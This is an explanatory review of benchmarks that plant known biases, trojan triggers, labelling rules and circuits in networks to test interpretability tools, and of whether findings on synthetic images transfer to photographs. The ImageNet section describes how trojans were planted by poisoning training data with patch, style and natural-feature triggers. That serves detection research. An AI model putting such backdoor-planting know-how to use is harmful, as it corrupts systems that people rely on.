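In some tests, researchers plant a mechanism in a network and check whether someone using an interpretability tool can work out what it is. The mechanism can be a bias, a hidden trigger, a labelling rule, or a set of internal parts that carry out a known calculation. This test is stricter than checking whether a heat map covers the right pixels, because a heat map that highlights a bird's wing may not show whether the network uses the wing's colour, shape or position.

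Few tools have done well on such tests. In one study, two explanation methods helped people no more than a sorted grid of images did. In another, people using the best single tool picked the right trigger from eight options slightly less than half the time.

### Biases planted in abstract animals

*Two4Two* (Schuessler, Weiß and Sixt, 2021) presents a generator that draws two abstract 3D animals for studies with people. Each animal has a spine of four blocks and a pair of arms at each end. Stretchy has both pairs of arms pointing outwards, while Peaky has one pair moved inwards. No participant knows these animals beforehand, so differences in prior knowledge matter less than with photographs. In an earlier study with photographs, some participants started reasoning about specific horse-riding equipment.

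The program also sets the colour of the animal and the background, the shape of the blocks, and the animal's rotation and posture. Researchers plant a bias by linking one of these settings to the class, for example by making Peakies blue more often than Stretchies. The arm positions of the two animals overlap slightly, so a network that uses only the arms makes some mistakes and can do better by using the bias as well.

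Schuessler and colleagues trained a network on images with a colour bias and a rotation bias. They then showed 30 people a grid of 150 images, sorted into five columns by the network's score, and asked them to rate statements about what the network had learned. Most people correctly confirmed that it had learned arm position (83%) and rejected posture (90%) and background (83%). Only 47% found the rotation bias, and 43% found the colour bias.

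About half the participants therefore missed each planted bias, and a good explanation method could help more of them find it. With only 30 people, though, a figure like 43% could be off by almost 20 points. The statements also named the biases, and agreeing with a statement is easier than thinking of the bias unprompted.

### Explanations compared with a plain grid

*Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?* (Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues, 2022) compared a sorted grid with two explanation methods, using the same animals. Each of the 240 participants saw only one of the three and then rated each attribute as relevant or irrelevant to the network.

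This time, colour gave extra information about the class mainly where the arm positions of the two animals overlapped, so it helped with exactly the images that the arms could not settle. Block shape followed the class only where the arms already made it clear, so the network did not need it. To find out what the network had actually learned, the researchers changed one setting at a time and compared its outputs:

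| Setting changed | Predictions that flipped (%) | *R*² |
|---|---|---|
| Arm position | 41.7 | 0.933 |
| Animal colour | 7.1 | 0.751 |
| Block shape | 3.9 | 0.307 |
| Bending of the spine | 3.6 | 0.000 |
| Rotation | 3.5 | 0.001 |
| Background colour | 2.6 | 0.006 |

*R*² measures how well a straight line predicts the change in the network's score from the change in the setting. Bending the spine flipped almost as many predictions as changing the block shape, but in no consistent direction. A participant who said that posture mattered would be wrong by *R*² but not clearly wrong by the number of flips, so even here the correct answer depends on how "mattered" is defined. The network also used block shape to some extent, although the task did not require it.

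One of the two explanation methods shows counterfactuals, which are versions of an image altered to change the network's answer. The network in this study converts an image into a list of numbers *z*, computes the score *w*·*z* + *b*, and can convert any list back into an image. Adding *αw* to *z* raises the score by *α*(*w*·*w*). For example, if *w* = (3, 4), then *w*·*w* = 25, so *α* = 0.1 raises the score by 2.5. Converting the new list back gives a picture of a similar animal with a higher score. If the animal gets redder as *α* increases, colour probably affects the score.

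The other method breaks the network's internal activity into recurring patterns, called concepts. It shows example images for each concept and highlights where the concept occurs in them.

Participants who saw the grid did better than those who saw concepts. Counterfactuals did about as well as the grid overall, and they helped people judge some attributes more accurately. Concepts may have done worse partly because of this particular network. The researchers showed the five concepts that correlated most strongly with the network's score, but the correlations were only 0.21 to 0.34, so even someone who understood all five would have learned little about the score. Participants' written answers revealed usability problems with all three displays.

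People who find a bias may not act on it. In pilot studies, participants judged a network fit for use even when they knew it was biased.

### Triggers hidden in an ImageNet network

The participants in the Two4Two studies saw images that contained the bias. Developers often can't rely on this, because the feature that makes a network fail may be missing from all their test images. In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) built a benchmark for this situation by planting 12 trojans in a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. A trojan is a learned link between a trigger and a wrong answer. For example, one of the 12 makes the network answer "bullfrog" when a picture contains a smiley emoji.

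The triggers come in three kinds, with four of each:

- **Patch.** The researchers paste a small picture, such as a clownfish, into the image. These triggers produced the planted answer in 92% to 98% of test images.
- **Style.** They repaint the whole image in a texture such as wood grain. These worked in 82% to 100% of images.
- **Natural feature.** The photograph already contains an ordinary object, such as a fork or a sandwich. These worked in only 31% to 43% of images.

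To plant a patch or style trigger, Casper and colleagues altered and relabelled about one training image in 3,000. For the natural features, they relabelled about one image in 1,500 without altering it. They blurred the edges of the patches so that the network couldn't simply learn to detect sharp edges. Half of the patch and style triggers were meant to work on only one class, so the researchers added those triggers to images of other classes as negative controls, leaving the labels unchanged. They then trained the network for two more passes through the data, which lowered its overall accuracy by 2.9 points.

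The tested tools are feature synthesis methods, which build images that push the network towards a chosen class without needing a photograph of the trigger. If the network has linked forks to cicadas, an image built to maximise the score for "cicada" may look like a fork.

Each method produced 100 images per trojan, and the researchers kept the ten that worked best. A separate group of 100 people then tried to pick the trigger from eight options, where guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. The table averages Casper and colleagues' results over the four triggers of each kind:

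| Method | Patch (%) | Style (%) | Natural feature (%) | All 12 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TABOR, an earlier trojan detector | 20 | 27 | 9 | 18 |
| Fourier visualisation of internal neurons | 11 | 18 | 7 | 12 |
| Fourier visualisation of the target class | 12 | 13 | 11 | 12 |
| CPPN visualisation of internal neurons | 29 | 10 | 33 | 24 |
| CPPN visualisation of the target class | 62 | 6 | 45 | 37 |
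| Adversarial patches | 48 | 18 | 25 | 30 |
| Feature-level adversaries, adjusted inputs | 51 | 12 | 80 | 47 |
| Feature-level adversaries, retrained generator | 42 | 13 | 71 | 42 |
| SNAFUE | 29 | 10 | 77 | 39 |
| All nine together | 58 | 8 | 81 | 49 |

Fourier visualisation builds a picture from waves, while CPPN visualisation uses a second small network to draw one. Feature-level adversaries come from an image generator, so they tend to contain recognisable objects. SNAFUE starts from such synthetic patches and searches a large collection of real images for ones that produce similar activity inside the network.

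Recognition varied widely between individual triggers, which the averages don't show. When the researchers adjusted the image generator's inputs, 98% of people recognised the fork, but only 1% did when the generator was retrained instead. Yet the two methods are closely related, and both made the sandwich obvious to almost everyone. Nobody picked wood grain after seeing either kind of CPPN visualisation. That is well below chance, so those pictures must have led people to choose other options. A developer without the answer key couldn't tell such misleading pictures from helpful ones.

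Using several tools at once partly solves the problem. People who saw the output of all nine methods got 49% right, but the difference from the best single method was not statistically significant.

The higher scores for natural features are hard to interpret because the answer options for those triggers were words, while the options for patches and styles were pictures. Casper and colleagues also tried replacing the human participants with CLIP. CLIP's average confidence in the correct trigger did not exceed 21% for any method, so it is not yet a good substitute.

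In a separate experiment, they tested 16 attribution methods on images that already contained a patch trigger. Most struggled to locate the patch better than an edge detector, and only occlusion consistently beat it. Occlusion had failed the quadrant test of Lei and colleagues, but a compact patch that controls the answer is probably a much better target for a method that covers one small area at a time.

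The benchmark later became the basis of a competition. Casper, Yun and colleagues (2024) report in *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* that the entries set a new record, but that it is still difficult to help people identify trojans reliably. The network also contained four triggers that the organisers kept secret from the entrants. *TextCAVs* (2024) describes the third-placed entry, which explains a class using concepts written as text, and reports that it identified all four. Finding undisclosed triggers is closer to real debugging than answering a question with eight options, but these four were all natural features, the kind that people had recovered most often in the original study.

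### A hidden rule for sorting digits

Stephen Casper, who led the trigger benchmark, also challenged other researchers to recover a whole labelling rule. He thought people who reverse-engineer networks had mostly chosen tasks that were too easy and whose solutions they already knew. He invented a rule that splits the MNIST digits into two classes of about equal size, and trained a small CNN on the resulting labels. The network reached about 96% accuracy on test images. To win, someone had to find the rule and explain how the network carried it out. Casper gave a few hints, including that the rule could be stated in one sentence and that a certain picture of a 1 might be useful.

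A small team solved the challenge at a hackathon. They examined a layer of 200 neurons just before the output and found that most of the variation in its activity lay along two directions. When they plotted the images along these directions, the points formed a V, with one class at the corner and the other spread along both arms. The team then generated pictures that strongly activated each neuron. Some looked like a 1, and others looked like a 1 with dark and light reversed.

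This suggested trying the picture from the hint, which turned out to lie at the far end of one arm. Its negative fitted the other arm. The team's rule gives each image the score

Σ *x*<sub>i</sub>(*h*<sub>i</sub> − 0.5)

where *x*<sub>i</sub> is the brightness of a pixel and *h*<sub>i</sub> is the brightness of the same pixel in the hint picture, from 0 to 1. The score is roughly half the brightness inside the shape of the 1 minus half the brightness outside it. Images with a high or low score belong to one class, and those in between belong to the other. This rule gave the same answer as the network for 96.2% of images.

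The team also tested the explanation by intervening in the network. They identified 48 neurons that detected the 1 and 31 that detected its negative, while the other 121 did nothing useful. When they held the first group at its minimum activity, the network's accuracy fell to chance on images that resembled the 1 but hardly changed on the rest. Holding the second group at its minimum had the same effect on images that resembled the negative. An earlier attempt had failed because the team set the neurons to zero, which was not their normal resting level.

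Casper confirmed the solution, so ordinary tools can recover a rule that someone else invented. But the picture in the hint was a large part of the rule. The generated pictures also showed a 1, so the team might have found the rule without the hint, though the challenge didn't test this. The team also solved a second challenge, in which a small transformer had learned to label pairs of whole numbers.

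### Known circuits and features without images

Researchers have built similar tests for tools that examine a network's internal parts. The three below use symbols or lists of numbers instead of images, so they provide only indirect evidence about CNNs.

For *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) trained 86 small transformers that each contain a known circuit, meaning the parts that carry out the task. A tool called Tracr can convert a program directly into a transformer, but most of the resulting weights are zero, unlike those of a trained network. Gupta and colleagues therefore used training to build most of these circuits into more realistic networks.

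Their method swaps activity between inputs. Suppose the task is to compute 3*x* + 2, and the researchers want component A to do it. They run the network on *x* = 1, but replace A's output with the output it gives for *x* = 4. The network should answer 14 instead of 5, and training penalises any other answer.

An earlier version of the method swapped only components in the circuit. Two components outside it could still have added *x* and subtracted *x* unnoticed, because their effects cancel out. The new version also swaps components outside the circuit and penalises any change in the answer. In this example, swapping only the component that adds *x* would change the answer from 5 to 8. In tests on 16 of the networks, components outside the circuit often affected the output after the older training, but had little effect after the new training.

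Gupta and colleagues compared five methods for finding circuits. ACDC, which changes the activity along connections to find the important ones, clearly beat subnetwork probing, which learns what parts of the network it can mask. An earlier comparison on a few tasks had not shown which was better. ACDC's results were not significantly different from those of a method that uses integrated gradients.

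This ranking may not hold for ordinary networks. The gradients in the trained networks were very small, possibly because the researchers had trained them until they passed every swap test. Such small gradients would put subnetwork probing and other gradient-based methods at a disadvantage unrelated to how well they find circuits in general.

*SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) tests sparse autoencoders, which split a network's activity into features that are each active only occasionally. The benchmark imitates a language model's activity without an underlying network. A program defines 16,384 features as directions in a 768-dimensional space, then adds up the few that are active (about 34 on average). Some features tend to occur together, and some can be active only when a broader feature is, as "golden retriever" implies "dog".

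Because the program records which features are active, the researchers can measure whether each unit of an autoencoder detects a real feature. They use the F1 score, which is high only if the unit rarely gives false alarms and rarely misses its feature. The best type of autoencoder reached about 0.88. Simple classifiers trained with the correct answers averaged 0.974 on the 4,096 most common features, so the data contained much of the information that the autoencoders missed.

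Another type, the Matching Pursuit autoencoder, reconstructed the activity most accurately but did poorly at finding the features. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso put the features into fewer dimensions, so that they overlapped more, its reconstructions improved while its F1 score fell. Good reconstruction is therefore weak evidence that an autoencoder has found the right features, and researchers studying a real language model would have no list of true features to check against.

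Brill and Ingebretsen Carlson build the hierarchy in their percolation data, described earlier, by starting with separate points and joining neighbouring clusters two at a time. Each join creates a variable that applies to every point in the combined cluster. If *a* joins *b*, *c* joins *d*, and the two pairs then join, *a* has its own variable, one shared with *b*, and one shared by all four points. The network must predict the sum of a point's variables divided by the square root of their number. If these three variables are 0.2, −0.5 and 1, the target for *a* is 0.7/√3, or about 0.40.

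Using a linear method, they recovered these variables better from the trained network's activity than from the raw input. But the results were similar in every layer, so they provide no evidence that the network builds up the sum step by step. Brill and Ingebretsen Carlson note that researchers would need to intervene in the network to test specific claims about how it works.

### Is a planted mechanism too easy to find?

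Casper and colleagues acknowledge that a trojan may be much easier to find than an ordinary fault, because planting one tends to create a strong link between the trigger and the network's output. Their participants also had an easier task because the synthesis tools worked on the affected class, which a developer wouldn't normally know, and the right answer was always among the eight options.

In response to a similar concern, Gupta and colleagues argue that their small networks still work as a "worst-case analysis", because a method that can't find the circuit there won't give faithful results on the largest language models. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso likewise call their benchmark a "lower-bound test". Sparse autoencoders rely on the assumption that features are directions in activation space. The benchmark is built to make this true, so the assumption can't be the reason a sparse autoencoder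 fails.

The view that failing a planted test counts against a method, while passing it proves little about real networks, is sound only if the planted case is easier in every way that matters to the method. This isn't always true. The very small gradients in InterpBench could make a circuit harder to find than a naturally learned one. The autoencoders in SynthSAEBench have only 4,096 units for 16,384 features, which encourages them to mix several features in one unit. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso chose this deliberately, because autoencoders for real language models also have fewer units than there are features to find. Casper and colleagues say it is unclear how strongly failing their own benchmark should count against a tool, because it has only 12 trojans and uses multiple-choice questions.

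The objection also applies more to some benchmarks than to others. Gupta and colleagues forced their networks to use a particular circuit, whereas the networks in the Two4Two studies and the MNIST challenge learned from labelled images in the usual way. The researchers chose which features would help predict the labels, but not how the network would represent them. The Two4Two biases were also designed to be subtle, and they influenced the network much less than the arm position did.

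A strong link between trigger and answer does not seem enough to make a mechanism easy to find. People rarely identified the style triggers, even though these almost always worked, while the much less reliable natural features were often easy to recognise. This comparison is uncertain because the triggers and answer formats differed. A better test would plant the same trigger at several strengths, by relabelling more or fewer training images, and measure how often people find it at each strength. If people still found it when its effect on the network was weak, there would be more reason to expect the same tool to find faults that nobody planted.

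## Do results on synthetic images hold for photographs?

Most people who train image networks want to use them on photographs or scans, so a finding about automata or drawn shapes helps them only if it also holds for those images. A limit found on synthetic images may not predict failure on photographs, and the explanation method that works best on drawings may not be the best one for photographs.

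Researchers could test the first question directly, because photographs have labels. For example, they could find the largest rule table that each of twenty networks can learn, then check whether the networks with lower limits make more mistakes on photographs. Lei and colleagues tested only three networks, which is too few for this comparison. The second question is harder to test because nobody knows the correct heat map for a photograph. The closest substitute is to make synthetic images more natural while keeping the correct heat map known, then check whether the ranking changes. The benchmark studies described so far rarely did either test, so most of the evidence on transfer is indirect.

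### Reasons for doubt

Designers of synthetic images try to allow only one way to find the right answer, whereas a photograph usually allows many. A network that can't compare two shapes may still recognise a fish by the fingers holding it, so failing on synthetic images may not make it less accurate on photographs. Success may not carry over either, because a network that could learn a pattern often relies on an easier cue when one is available.

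Synthetic images also have unnatural statistics. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph usually have similar values, and near objects partly hide distant ones. In a typical rule 30 image, knowing one pixel doesn't help to predict the next one in the row. Generators can reproduce some statistics of natural scenes by layering random shapes. Martin and Wallis (2025), in *Controlled Synthetic Environments for Studying Mid-Level Vision*, propose rendering scenes of overlapping, unfamiliar 3D shapes, in which researchers could still vary one feature at a time, such as colour. They report no experiments, so we don't know whether results from such scenes would transfer better to photographs.

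A third problem is that many of the tested networks start from weights learned on colour photographs. For example, a filter that subtracts a pixel's green value from its red value always outputs zero on a black-and-white automaton image, and only full retraining can change that.

### Four designs between drawings and photographs

Several benchmarks use natural material while keeping the correct answer partly known. *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance* (Yang and Kim, 2019) introduced BAM, which pastes photographed objects onto photographed scenes. *Benchmarking the Influence of Pre-training on Explanation Performance in MR Image Classification* (Oliveira, Clark and colleagues, 2023) added artificial lesions to real brain scans. CLEVRTEX, described earlier, applies realistic materials to rendered objects. *ImageNet-D* (Zhang, Pan and colleagues, 2024) used a diffusion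 model, a network that produces pictures from written descriptions.

| Benchmark | What looks natural | What researchers know | What they give up |
|---|---|---|---|
| BAM | Objects and scenes | Which of two networks depends more on the object | Natural composition, and the importance of each pixel |
| Lesion scans | The brain around the lesions | Which pixels belong to lesions | Real lesions and a medically meaningful task |
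| CLEVRTEX | Materials and lighting | The outline of every object | Everyday objects and settings |
| ImageNet-D | The whole picture | The object and setting they asked for | Exact control, and labels that need no checking |

XAI-TRIS with ImageNet backgrounds belongs with these too, though its T and L shapes are still drawn.

### From plain objects to textured ones

CLEVRTEX shows how much a ranking can change between two synthetic benchmarks. SPAIR, the best method at separating objects in plain scenes, found no objects in textured ones. A rank correlation is 1 if two rankings are identical, −1 if they are reversed, and near 0 if they are unrelated. The original scores that Karazija and colleagues report for ten methods give a rank correlation of 0.15 between plain and textured scenes, or 0.58 if SPAIR is excluded.

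By contrast, when the researchers switched to new shapes and materials in the textured scenes, only two methods with similarly low scores swapped places in the ranking. A ranking can therefore hold across images of one style and still fail to hold for another style.

Karazija and colleagues argue that methods are unlikely to work on real images until they can solve CLEVRTEX. They didn't test the ten methods on photographs, but they cite one case that supports their argument. IODINE's developers had found that it tended to group pixels by colour and failed on natural images. On CLEVRTEX, methods of this type again mostly picked out regions of consistent colour. The failures on synthetic and natural images seem to have the same cause, which is better evidence of transfer than low scores on both would be alone.

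Methods do not always score higher on plain scenes, though. Slot Attention averaged 37% on the original plain scenes and 63% on plain objects with textured backgrounds. Methods of its type tend to assign parts of the background to nearby objects, and a textured background may make this less likely. The comparison is uncertain because the plain score varied by about 25 points between runs.

### Failures on generated pictures

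Zhang and colleagues prompted the diffusion model with phrases such as "a backpack in the wheat field" or "a knitted backpack". They combined objects from 113 categories with 468 backgrounds, 47 textures and 32 materials. CLIP classified about 94% to 96% of these pictures correctly, compared with 75% of ImageNet photographs. The unusual combinations alone therefore did not make the pictures hard to classify, perhaps because the diffusion model produces clear, typical objects.

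To make the test hard, the researchers kept only pictures that four networks all got wrong. People then checked that each remaining picture showed the right kind of object, or one that could serve the same purpose. On the 4,835 pictures left, ResNet101's accuracy was 13%, compared with 68% on ImageNet. Most of this drop probably comes from the selection, so we can't use it to estimate how often the network would fail on a photograph of a backpack in a wheat field.

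The scores of models that answer in words should be interpreted separately. MiniGPT-4 got 72%, but it only had to choose between the correct category and the wrong category that CLIP ranked as most likely, so guessing would give 50%.

The ranking of networks is more useful here than the scores, because Zhang and colleagues also report accuracy on two sets of photographs. Across 25 models, higher accuracy on ImageNet generally went with higher accuracy on ImageNet-D. But the ten ordinary classifiers and CLIP networks in their main comparison show a different pattern:

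| Networks compared | Rank correlation of ImageNet-D with ImageNet | Rank correlation of ImageNet-D with ObjectNet |
|---|---|---|
| All ten | −0.20 | 0.77 |
| The seven that are not CLIP | 0.43 | 0.43 |

I calculated these correlations from the published scores of only ten networks. ObjectNet shows objects in unusual positions and settings, so it makes sense that its scores agree better with those on ImageNet-D. Nearly all the difference comes from CLIP, which did much better than the other networks on both datasets. Three of the four networks used to select the pictures were versions of CLIP, which should have put the CLIP networks at a disadvantage, so their lead is fairly good evidence that a synthetic test can detect an advantage that also exists on photographs.

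Training on generated pictures also improved accuracy on photographs. When Zhang and colleagues trained a ResNet18 further on ImageNet plus generated pictures, its accuracy on ObjectNet was 26.1%, compared with 21.5% without extra images and 24.8% with extra ImageNet photographs. On ImageNet, accuracy rose by 0.9 points with the generated pictures and 4.1 points with the extra photographs. The generated pictures came from categories that ObjectNet also contains, which may explain part of the gain on ObjectNet.

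However, two synthetic tests of the same general ability can give conflicting results. Zhang and colleagues tried four training methods that make networks more robust to noise, blur and similar damage in ImageNet-C, a set of altered photographs. None improved the score on ImageNet-D. One of the four was training on the repainted images that Geirhos and colleagues used to reduce reliance on texture. But the networks were all ResNet50s that scored close to 10% on ImageNet-D, and its pictures had been selected partly with a ResNet50, so the test could show little difference between the networks.

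### Objects pasted onto scenes

BAM has ten kinds of object and ten kinds of scene, with 1,000 images of every combination, so the object doesn't help to identify the scene. Yang and Kim trained one ResNet-50 to classify the objects and another to classify the scenes, using the same images.

Removing the objects from the test images cut the object network's accuracy from 91% to chance, while the scene network's rose slightly, from 94% to 95.5%. Replacing the scenes with grey had the opposite effect. A good explanation method should therefore give the objects more importance in the object network than in the scene network. This comparison doesn't require knowing the correct importance of any pixel.

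The researchers scored the methods in three ways:

- **Contrast between networks.** The importance of the object in the object network, minus its importance in the scene network.
- **Contrast between images.** How often the scene network's map gives a region less importance with an object pasted there than with the original scene showing.
- **Stability.** How often the importance of a region changes by less than 10% when the researchers add a dog-like pattern adjusted to leave the network's output almost unchanged.

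Grad-CAM, a class activation method that weights each filter's grid using gradients, did well on all three. The plain gradient did well on the last two but had low contrast between networks. Most of the other methods gave the dog-like pattern much more importance in over 80% of images.

That last result may overstate the problem, because Yang and Kim kept only positive importance scores. If some pixels in the pattern raise the output by 3 and others lower it by 3, the pattern has no overall effect, but the positive scores alone would make it look important. The network does respond to those pixels, so highlighting them is not clearly a mistake.

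In another experiment, the number of scene classes containing dogs varied from one to ten. When dogs appeared only in bamboo forests, removing them lowered accuracy on that class from 97% to 78%. When they appeared in seven or more classes, removing them changed accuracy by at most two points. Grad-CAM's scores for the dog closely followed this decline in the dog's effect on accuracy. Guided backpropagation's scores hardly changed, and the dog's edges stayed visible in its maps throughout.

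This ranking differs from the one on automata, where guided backpropagation did best when the intact quadrant moved around. Each ranking could be right for its own task. In the automaton images, the informative region differs from the rest in its fine pattern, so a method that highlights fine detail may find that region even if its maps describe the network poorly. BAM compares two networks on the same image, so a map that mostly reflects the image scores poorly.

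### Artificial lesions in real brain scans

Oliveira and colleagues used scans of about 1,000 healthy adults and added three to five bright spots to each slice. In one class the spots were round, and in the other they were irregular. The measure of roundness was

4π × area / perimeter²

which is 1 for a circle, about 0.79 for a square and 0.38 for a rectangle six times as long as it is wide. Round lesions had to score above 0.8 and irregular ones below 0.4. Telling these shapes apart has no medical purpose. The more natural task would be to separate healthy from diseased brains, but it isn't clear what a correct map for "healthy" should highlight.

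The researchers scored each heat map by its rank accuracy, as in CLEVR-XAI, with the lesions as the correct area. They applied seven attribution methods to VGG-16 networks, using 2,371 test images that all the networks classified correctly. The methods differed greatly, and a single method could produce a very good map for one image and a very poor one for another.

Some of the low scores may understate how well the methods work. All the lesions in an image are of the same type, so a network could classify the image from just one. The maps often missed some lesions, but omitting them would be correct if the network had ignored them.

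The study also tested whether pretraining on photographs affects heat maps. It compared networks pretrained on ImageNet with networks pretrained to tell male from female brain scans. The ImageNet networks classified lesions more accurately, but their heat maps were worse when the researchers had retrained only a few layers. Among networks with similar accuracy, those pretrained on scans gave better maps for every method.

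Deconvolution's results changed the most. It often produced a regular grid over the whole brain when the network had been pretrained on ImageNet, but assigned more importance to the lesions when the network had been pretrained on scans and then extensively retrained. The networks tested on automata also started from ImageNet weights, so pretraining may partly explain why deconvolution failed there. Oliveira and colleagues tested only one architecture, so the size of this effect in others is unknown.

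The realistic background also changed how well simple edge filters did. They had beaten nearly all attribution methods on some of the drawn T and L shapes. Gjølbye and colleagues show two lesion scans on which the filters failed, and explain that the lesions lack clear edges. Two examples can't establish a ranking, but they support the earlier suspicion that the filters did well because of how the program drew the shapes.

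### Does failing an easy test settle the matter?

Yang and Kim accept that a method may do well on BAM and still do badly on real images. But they argue that a method that fails an easier test is also likely to fail harder ones. On this view, if a method gets a simple, known answer wrong, there is no good reason to trust it where nobody can check the answer.

A test on plain images revealed a weakness in TCAV that its score on more natural images had not. TCAV measures whether a concept, such as "dog" or "red", affects a network's output. It finds the direction in the network's internal activity that separates examples of the concept from other images, then tests whether moving in that direction would raise the score for a class. On BAM, which uses the more natural images, TCAV had the best contrast between networks. In *Best of both worlds*, Schrouff, Baur and colleagues (2021) tested it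 on a network that classified red and green bars by their orientation. Colour had nothing to do with the label, and the network was 100% accurate on test images, but TCAV still reported a significant effect of colour in two of the three layers.

As with planted mechanisms, though, failing a synthetic test is a reason to reject a method only if the test is easier than photographs in every way that matters to the method. The automaton quadrants did not meet this condition for occlusion, which failed on them but was the most reliable method for finding trigger patches in ImageNet photographs.

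The reason for a failure therefore matters more than the simplicity of the images. TCAV's error probably comes from counting how often a concept would raise the score while ignoring by how much. This can make a tiny effect look significant, which could happen with photographs too. Occlusion's failure may come from its settings, which Lei and colleagues could check by covering larger patches with an intermediate grey. For deconvolution, they could repeat the test with networks trained from random weights. If a method still failed after such changes, we would have much more reason to expect it to fail on photographs.
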